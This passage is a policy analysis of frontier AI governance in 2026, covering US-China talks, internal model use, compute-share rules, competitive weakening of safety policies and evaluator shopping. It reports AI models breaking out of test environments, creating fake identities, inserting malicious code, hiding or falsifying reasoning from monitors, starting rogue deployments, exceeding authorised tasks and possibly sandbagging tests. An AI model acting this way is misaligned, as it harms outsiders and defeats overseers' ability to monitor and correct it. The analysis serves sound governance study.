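Separately, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their May summit in Beijing to hold new US-China talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September they agreed to set up the hotline for AI incidents. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that the hotline's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

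Before the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Such an exchange could be a first step towards common tests. Afterwards, Bessent reported a narrower agreement between the presidents that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither commitment obliges a government to test a model or restrict its release. The presidents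 were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Meanwhile, the United States was using chips as leverage for a different purpose. In November it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips and required licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Singapore was included even though it had helped lead the network's joint tests. Under Belfield's agreement, a country would instead qualify for chips through a good record on AI safety.

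### Would countries go easy on their own companies?

A government that hosts a frontier developer has a strong reason to be lenient. Early release brings it tax revenue, jobs and prestige, while an epidemic that starts with a badly tested model could kill people anywhere. Marland's regulator might carry out every required test without trying very hard.

Aviation regulators recognize one another's certifications, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how this system can fail. The American regulator let Boeing do much of the certification work itself, and other countries largely relied on the American approval. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did. Europe's regulator did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

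Supporters of an agency can reply that the problem in that case was too little outside checking, which the agency would provide. It could repeat a sample of each country's tests. It could also check institutes the way medical laboratories are checked, with samples whose contents the examiner already knows. The agency would send every institute a model with a known dangerous skill, and an institute that missed the skill would have to improve before other countries accepted its certificates. An institute might try harder on a test it recognised, so the agency would still need to repeat some real evaluations.

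Other governments would have their own reasons to complain. Belfield argues that countries with strict rules would not want to supply chips to a "compute haven", a country whose lax rules attract developers. Peer pressure has some effect in finance, where members of the Financial Action Task Force review each other's rules against money laundering. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that those rules work through banks, while a developer with its own data centre has no such intermediary.

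This reply is convincing for Marland, which needs imported chips, but much less convincing for China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. China is already cut off from the best chips, so losing certification would do it little harm. The United States designs most of those chips and depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make them. That gives allies some leverage, but Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and would be very unlikely to stop supplying it because CAISI had been too lenient with an American model. Allies could more easily reject the American certificate and test the model themselves, as the European Commission can already do with models on sale in the EU.

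## Powerful models kept for internal use

A foreign regulator can test a model sold in its country, but not one the developer keeps for internal use. Rules triggered by public release don't apply to such a model, even in the developer's own country.

Suppose Heron's developer keeps the model for its own staff, who use a version that refuses nothing because refusals get in the way of research. They let it read the company's code and start training runs. Companies often use such "helpful-only" versions internally, as Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Strangers can't ask Heron how to grow a virus, but a spy could steal it, an employee could misuse it, and Heron itself could sabotage the company's work or help build a more dangerous successor.

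### Which risks depend on public access

| Danger | How much public access adds | What remains if the model stays internal |
|---|---|---|
| A novice or small group makes a known biological weapon | A great deal, because far more people can try | Theft, or misuse by staff and contractors |
| Criminals carry out cyberattacks | A great deal | Theft, or attacks by the model itself during tests |
| A state-backed team designs a new weapon | Less, because such a team may be able to steal the model | Theft by spies |
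| A model deceives or sabotages its developer | Little | Nearly all of the danger |
| AI research moves too fast for people to control | Little, mainly through sales that pay for research | Nearly all of the danger |

For known weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) focuses on people who use the company's products or steal a model's weights. According to the policy, sabotage by a misaligned model is likely to be a danger mainly inside AI companies at first, because a model there could influence how the company trains later models and what evidence the company sees about their safety. Once AI can do most of the research, the policy also calls for controls on insiders, including the chief executive.

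Models have already harmed outsiders during tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. In the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models were running without cyber safeguards and reached the internet because an outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A law that requires more testing should therefore also set standards for containing the models being tested.

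Many people who are neither staff nor customers may also have access. Over eleven months, Anthropic turned its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone who wanted help with a weapon might have found it easier to become a contractor than to get past the public filters.

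### What the companies have not released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources. It reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. The sources described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

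Staff at AI companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Under one proposal, the companies would keep the full models to themselves and sell narrower products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *Stop training new models* adds that researchers see risks in internal testing and use too.

OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic's answer addresses the problem more directly, because slower releases do little about a model that staff are already using.

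The sources were anonymous, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But there is public evidence that the companies' internal models are ahead of their released ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", which seemed somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used both models heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions it trains in normal research.

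By October Anthropic had finished training two more, Models 3 and 4. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's research for 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but this is much weaker evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews.

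The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that internal models rule out the idea that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have reached that conclusion. A regulator that sees a model only when its developer wants to sell it could make the same mistake.

### Why existing rules miss internal use

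Kwon and Casper examined two state laws, a federal bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, and the EU's rules as they stood in January 2026.

| Framework | Does it cover internal use? | When must the developer reassess a model? | What can officials learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, if the company builds the model into a system for its own use | When the model changes materially, which the developer judges | A general account of the company's safety process, and serious incidents; full model reports only for models on the market |
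| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the use is "extensive", which the law doesn't define | The developer decides which changes matter; it sends summaries of internal risks every quarter | Summaries without test data; incident reports; warnings from protected whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same | Summaries without test data; incident reports; a register of developers, but not of their models |
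| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers must take part in testing, but the ban on deployment applies only to models that leave their custody | The bill assumes a single moment of deployment | Code, data and weights on request, if officials know whom to ask |

The first gap the study identifies is unclear scope. Suppose ten researchers try Heron in January, 200 use it for daily work in March, and by May it runs half the company's experiments. Throughout, this use both gets work done and helps improve the model, so the company could call all of it research. Neither state law specifies whether "extensive" refers to the number of users, the amount of computing or how much the company relies on the results.

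The second is one-time assessment. A product that customers depend on usually has fixed versions, and a regulator can examine each one. Heron's developer could test it in January and then train it on company code every day through February. If the developer judged each change too small to matter, Heron might be much more capable by March and still not have been reassessed. Quarterly summaries would help, but they could be out of date within weeks.

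The third gap is that officials may not know an internal model exists, whereas customers, journalists and rivals notice a public one. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let officials demand Heron's weights from its developer, but they would first have to find out that the developer had trained a model large enough for the bill to cover. New York's register partly solves this problem by identifying the companies.

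Legislators have the same difficulty. After the July break-ins, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that the company had not fully explained which models and what period the review covered, and had not confirmed that there were no other incidents.

### Could restricting release speed up research?

Serving a popular model to the public takes a lot of computing power, which the developer can use for research if a regulator blocks the release. Suppose Heron's developer has 100,000 H100-class chips. It uses 40,000 for research and 20,000 for customers of older models, and has set aside 40,000 for Heron's launch. If it cannot launch Heron, it could immediately double its research computing by using the chips it had set aside, and its researchers could still use Heron in their work.

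Progress would probably be less than twice as fast, because research also depends on people, ideas and time. The company would also lose the revenue from Heron, and if customers bought more of the older models instead, many of the 40,000 chips would stay busy serving them. The objection is therefore strongest for a rich company facing a short delay. It is a good reason for a regulator to ask what the company will do with the chips, but not for giving the public Heron, since a successor built faster next year may be less dangerous than a biological weapon this year.

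In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested a way to control this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require developers to use at least 70% of their computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. Both figures are examples. For Heron's developer, they would work out as follows:

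| Use | Share | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Running models for outside customers | At least 70% | 70,000 |
| Published safety research | At least 25% | 25,000 |
| Everything else, including training stronger models | At most 5% | 5,000 |

Training Heron took about 46 days on 50,000 chips. With 5,000 chips, a run of the same size would take about 460 days and leave no chips for other experiments. The company could still earn money from its existing models.

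Auditors with access similar to an employee's would check how the company used its chips. The company could not train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise, it could have a friendly customer generate training data on the 70,000 chips and sell it back to the company.

Under the publication rule, auditors don't have to decide which research counts as safety work, which is hard because much safety work also makes models more capable. A company that used its safety chips to build a better model would pay the whole cost and then have to share the results with its rivals. The project would start with a safety share of about 5%, see whether the rule worked, and raise the share later.

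### Objections to the computing shares

Publication could make the safety research less useful. A company might avoid running experiments on its best model if it had to publish the code, and study something less realistic instead. The project would let auditors approve redactions, but the auditors would then have to make some of the judgements that the rule was meant to avoid.

A fixed share also becomes less restrictive as a company grows. If Heron's developer bought another 300,000 chips, its 5% share would rise to 20,000 chips, and a run of Heron's size would take about 115 days. The project would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares, but developers might make their models underperform in those tests. The project also concedes that fixed shares add most of their delay at fairly low levels of capability, when delay is least valuable.

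The proposal may also work against a restriction on release. A company that must use 70% of its chips for customers has a stronger reason to sell Heron, because customers may not need that many chips for older models. A regulator that kept Heron off the market would have to let the company leave some chips idle or rent them to others.

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already impose such rules. In the comments on its post, one reader replied that no statute mentions shares of computing power and that a law and its regulations would take four to six years. The project's members expected AI to automate coding fully between 2027 and 2030, so the rules could arrive too late. Other readers answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days and officials had already restricted models in 2026 without a specific law. The June export order shows how quickly officials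 can act, but it needed only one letter and lasted 18 days. Auditors would have to work inside companies for years, and without a statute a company could send them away as soon as they found something serious.

China would not have to follow American rules. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so the proposal could gain months, but not much more unless China adopted similar limits.

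### Reports, security and review

Lawmakers could start with smaller changes, such as requiring companies to report regularly on the risks of every powerful model they use, including those they don't sell. Anthropic's policy already provides for such reports. Its February report covered several dangers, including that a model might copy itself outside the company, plant faults in its successor's training data or keep running without permission.

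Reports that cover internal models can still be unconvincing. METR (2026) found that the February report's section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was poor evidence of the overall risk. In August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

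Outside reviewers can assess models better if they see the company's data. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not yet make these deployments hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. But any of the four companies could have withdrawn without explanation, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions.

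Anthropic also redacted much of METR's November report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up AI development too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weak reason to keep them from a regulator. Kwon and Casper suggest that developers give officials the underlying test data in confidence, as banks and nuclear plants already do.

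Security rules would address the risk of theft, which a report can only describe. A developer might have to keep Heron's weights on isolated networks, limit who can change the model and watch for spies among its staff. These measures cost money and can delay development. Anthropic told Axios that it had postponed the main training of a recent model to improve security.

The strongest of these changes would be to require a review before a company starts relying on a model. California and New York already expect large developers to review their own risk assessments before extensive internal use. A stricter law could let someone outside the company decide whether to allow that use. Kwon and Casper describe two kinds of trigger for a review. A law could require one when a model does important work, gets access to sensitive systems or runs with fewer safeguards. This fits the danger well but depends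 on honest reporting. Or it could require one when the total computing a company uses to run the model passes a set limit, which is easier to check but may lead to reviews of harmless work.

### When these duties restrain development

Reporting to the government barely slows a developer, and a security rule delays the developer only until the protections are ready. A review before internal use can slow the developer much more if the reviewer forbids it to use the model for AI research.

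The AI Futures Project offers a simple version of this limit as an alternative to the computing shares. Companies could use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. Anthropic finished Model 2 in July 2026, so it could not use the model for AI research until April 2027. The public might get a new model before the developer's researchers could use it, which would give outsiders time to find its faults. One reader objected that regulators would struggle to define when training ends, since companies keep adjusting their models. A developer could also keep training stronger models during the wait, with less practical experience of how they behave.

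Anthropic's policy allows the company to cross a warning threshold without having to stop development. One such threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the November findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its plan for that situation is mainly closer monitoring, better security, alignment tests and reports with outside review. The policy also recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard if its competitors do not.

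A law that required that argument before further development would in effect pause any developer that could not make it. The AI Futures Project would eventually go further and limit the risk itself, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. In its example, a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and the limit reduces that to about 40%. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk largely by judgement, so the government's choice of assessors would heavily affect how fast a company could develop AI.

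## How competition weakens safeguards

Anthropic first made its strictest standards depend on its competitors in February 2026. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company would have stopped developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes the policy as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic could always revise the policy and has done so many times.

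### What three companies promised and changed

These are the main revisions, most of them from the policy's own changelog:

| Date | Removed or loosened | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every three months became tests every six; a fixed safety buffer went | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
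| May 2025 | The requirement to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | The commitment to pause whatever competitors do | Public safety goals, regular risk reports, outside review |
| July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports for all staff with regular clearance; now at least 200 employees get them | A duty to disclose when the public version has redactions |

Competition doesn't explain all of these changes. Anthropic moved to six-month testing because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve their methods, and Anthropic (2026) admits finishing one round three days late. The May 2025 change to its security standard is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from jailbreaks, but it made the change the same month it released its first model under that standard.

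Anthropic attributed the February 2026 rewrite of its policy to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

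The policy replaces the old pledge with commitments that depend on competitors' models and safeguards. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same case, it will match or exceed their protections.

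Suppose Heron's developer, which is two months ahead of one careful rival and one careless one, adopted these terms. Neither commitment would oblige it to wait, because its lead is too short for the first to apply and the careless rival keeps the second from applying. Yet a binding promise would matter most in a close race with one careless company. The developer could still pause voluntarily, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider doing so.

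The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the rewrite broke its commitments. In exchange, they got more information. The company now publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one goal in October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system to look for jailbreaks of its biological weapons filters. Outside reviewers can also criticise its risk reports, as METR has. But if the company goes ahead despite their criticism, reviewers can only embarrass it, whereas under the old policy going ahead would have broken a promise.

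In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's. Critics objected to this clause and to a change that made testing for political disinformation voluntary, according to Fortune (2025).

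The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. They also don't stop several companies from loosening their safeguards one after another. Suppose a rival releases a model whose filter catches only half of dangerous virology requests. Heron's developer could relax its own filter from 99.9% to 99%, and a third company could then go to 98%. Both would still be much stricter than the rival, but each step would make the public less safe.

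Google DeepMind has a similar condition in the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, which says the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. In September 2025, a revision added harmful manipulation to the listed dangers and extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company policies. Several of these policies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%.

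These policies now matter legally. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, but a developer can avoid a violation by first loosening the framework and publishing the change with its reasons. Companies have also started to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI published one in May 2026 and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal use.

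### The incentive in numbers

Suppose Heron's developer and one rival each choose strict or loose safeguards. The table gives the developer's profit in invented units, and the rival faces the same choice with the same numbers.

| Heron's developer chooses | Rival is strict | Rival is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 1 |
| Loose | 4 | 2 |

The developer gets 1 more from loose safeguards than from strict ones, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both choose loose safeguards and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 with strict ones. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

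Suppose a law now imposes a penalty of 2 for loose safeguards. The payoffs for loose safeguards fall to 2 and 0, so strict safeguards are better by 1 whatever the other company does. Both companies choose strict safeguards and get 3 each, more than they earned without the law. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law requiring safeguards that it wouldn't adopt alone. But the penalty has to be likely as well as large. If the regulator catches only half of violations, the expected penalty is 1, which just cancels the gain from loose safeguards.

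The law works less well if it doesn't cover the rival. The rival then chooses loose, while Heron's developer still complies because it would get 1 by being strict and 0 by being loose. Without the law it would get 2, so it has a reason to lobby for a weaker rule. But it would get 3 if the law covered the rival too, since both would then be strict. A company in this position should prefer a wider law to a weaker one, but will probably ask for the weaker one if it thinks it can't get the wider one.

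The payoffs count only the companies' profits, not the harm a catastrophe would do to others. They also include no reward from customers or employees for caution. Amodei thinks customers and employees do reward it, and calls the effect a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. If a reputation for strictness were worth more than 1 in the table, it would have the same effect as a penalty.

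Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better practices. Recruitment may also reward some safeguards more than others, because an engineer can admire a company for publishing alignment research but may never hear that it ran a virology trial with too few people.

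### When the winner takes everything

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a richer model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1, and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds another team winning.

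When the teams know each other's skill, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.3, for an expected payoff of almost 0.3. Letting the leader win would give the second team only 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so it would choose to overtake. With the same lead and enmity of only 0.2, the leader could choose full safety.

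In this model, more teams can make a disaster more likely. So can more information, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win. But the model has only one prize, which fits a race to superintelligence better than today's AI market, where several companies can make money at once and a developer that launches a month late can stay in business.

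### What a month's delay costs

A month's delay is still expensive. Dean Ball wrote Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June 2026, while the government was restricting Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Ball argues that companies recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, and writes that "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window". Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in this argument, but the economics apply to its competitors too.

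Suppose Heron would earn $6 billion, spread evenly over six months, before a better model replaces it. If a review delays the launch by 30 days and the better model still arrives on time, Heron's developer loses a month of sales, or $1 billion. A 90-day delay, the maximum in the draft order that Trump shelved in May, would cost the developer $3 billion, half the revenue.

The real loss could be smaller. Some customers would keep paying for the developer's older models in the meantime, and part of the review could overlap with tests the company would have run anyway. The loss depends most on whether rivals have to wait too. If every company's next model is 30 days late, Heron's six months start later but don't get shorter, and its developer loses much less.

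Fines can be small compared with the revenue from launching early. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion, and its average monthly revenue is about €4.2 billion. If Heron brought in more than 36% of that revenue, skipping tests to launch a month early would earn the company more than the maximum fine. The Commission's power to withdraw the model is therefore the stronger deterrent.

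Ball also argues that developers can't improve their safeguards without large-scale use. Fable 5's biology classifier partly supports this, since Anthropic greatly reduced its false alarms within months of launch. But Anthropic launched with tight restrictions and loosened them later, so the example is better evidence for a cautious release than for a fast one.

### Easier evaluators and narrower thresholds

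Developers that must undergo testing can look for an easier test. Anthropic (2026) warned in its June framework about "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire whichever evaluator requires the least and judges most leniently.

This can happen even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators could examine Heron, and each has an independent 20% chance of missing its virology problem. If a regulator picks one at random, the chance of a wrong pass is 20%. If the developer can quietly commission all five and submit the most favorable report, that chance rises to 67%, because only one of them has to miss the problem. Companies should therefore have to disclose every evaluation they order, including those they abandon.

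Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators, for example on the rigor of their public reasoning, and assign the highly rated ones to developers at random when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay them, and a waiting period could stop evaluators from immediately joining companies they had judged. Credit-rating agencies show why it matters who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the top ratings turned out to be badly wrong.

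Developers can also end up below a legal threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training, many of them much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on figures from the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same year, starts at that number, so it would miss most of these models. Anthropic didn't need to lobby for this gap, and its June framework proposed a lower threshold.

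Thresholds in company policies can narrow too. In July, Anthropic specified that its warning threshold for automated AI research would not be crossed if overall progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company says the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Competition may have played no part in the revision, but a company that writes its own threshold will feel some pressure to settle close questions in its own favour.

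### Lobbying

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company opposes a rule because of its cost or its flaws. After Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, Calvin listed actions that seemed inconsistent with the company's warnings, including the bill, the end of the pause commitment and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei replied by listing costly decisions, such as supporting California's SB 53, filtering biology questions aggressively, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions had substantial costs, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

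Both lists fit the payoff table. A company that earns 1 under a rule its rival escapes can lobby some politicians for a wider rule while lobbying others for a weaker one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

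### Other countries and open weights

Governments, like companies, have some reason to loosen safeguards, because a strict country may lose business to a lax one. In its policy, Anthropic asks countries to harmonise their rules, including how much evidence they require, to avoid a race to the bottom.

The strength of this pressure depends on the length of the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's November estimate that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A 30-day review could make Heron's developer lose its lead over an American rival but not over a Chinese one, and one American law can cover both American companies. The warning that China will win is therefore a weak objection to a month of testing, but a much stronger one to restrictions that last a year.

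The lag matters more for open-weight models, since the best of them are Chinese and nobody can restrict them once they are released. Amodei's range is consistent with ChinaTalk's average of about seven months between American and Chinese models. Both figures describe Chinese models in general, so they are approximate for open weights, and the gap may vary by skill. One hundred days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was still well behind the best closed models at hacking.

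If Heron's developer restricts the model on 1 March and the lag is seven months, anyone may be able to download a similar model in October. China's filing rules would do little to stop that. Users abroad could run the other model without a virology filter. Heron's filter would then protect the public only from people who didn't know about that model or couldn't get it. Heron's developer might call the filter pointless, much as Anthropic argued in June that weaker models could match what Fable 5 had done. A clause like OpenAI's would let the developer act on that argument.

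The filter would still be worth keeping for now. Kimi K3 is far too large to run on an ordinary computer, and the companies that host such models could apply their own filters. A novice is also more likely to try a familiar chatbot than to rent a cluster of chips. But the filter would have become much less useful against a capable group, and laboratories and software companies would have had only those seven months to prepare.

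### Companies that held back anyway

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. No American law required OpenAI to hold it back. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

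This is good evidence that a company under heavy competition will sometimes give up a launch, but weaker evidence about safeguards against misuse. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so caution was partly in the company's commercial interest. Skill in virology doesn't make Heron any worse for most customers, and might attract some.

OpenAI had already slowed down in August, after the Hugging Face attack and the discovery of how good Astra was at hacking. It began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also tightened the controls on its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores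 on its attempts. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. Incidents can push companies to adopt stricter safeguards, at least while people remember what happened.

Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products on time and had disclosed a similar delay in its October securities filing. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. Evaluators working inside the company could confirm such claims in future, and Anthropic has begun letting some in.

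Holding back Mythos probably set Anthropic back more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept it from general release between February and June and likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also dropped its written commitment to pause that February. It loosened its policy but acted more cautiously than the policy required, so a company may be more or less cautious than its documents suggest.

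### Proposals for a shared capability limit

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea eight days later. They said common standards would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals, and noted that their September pause had hurt their competitive position, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

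Pachocki's main metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the correct next word a 25% chance every time, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

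Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't register what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. The Chinese report gives figures for four older OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

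| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure and would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase scores if the training tasks are flawed. Kaplan would instead combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside companies.

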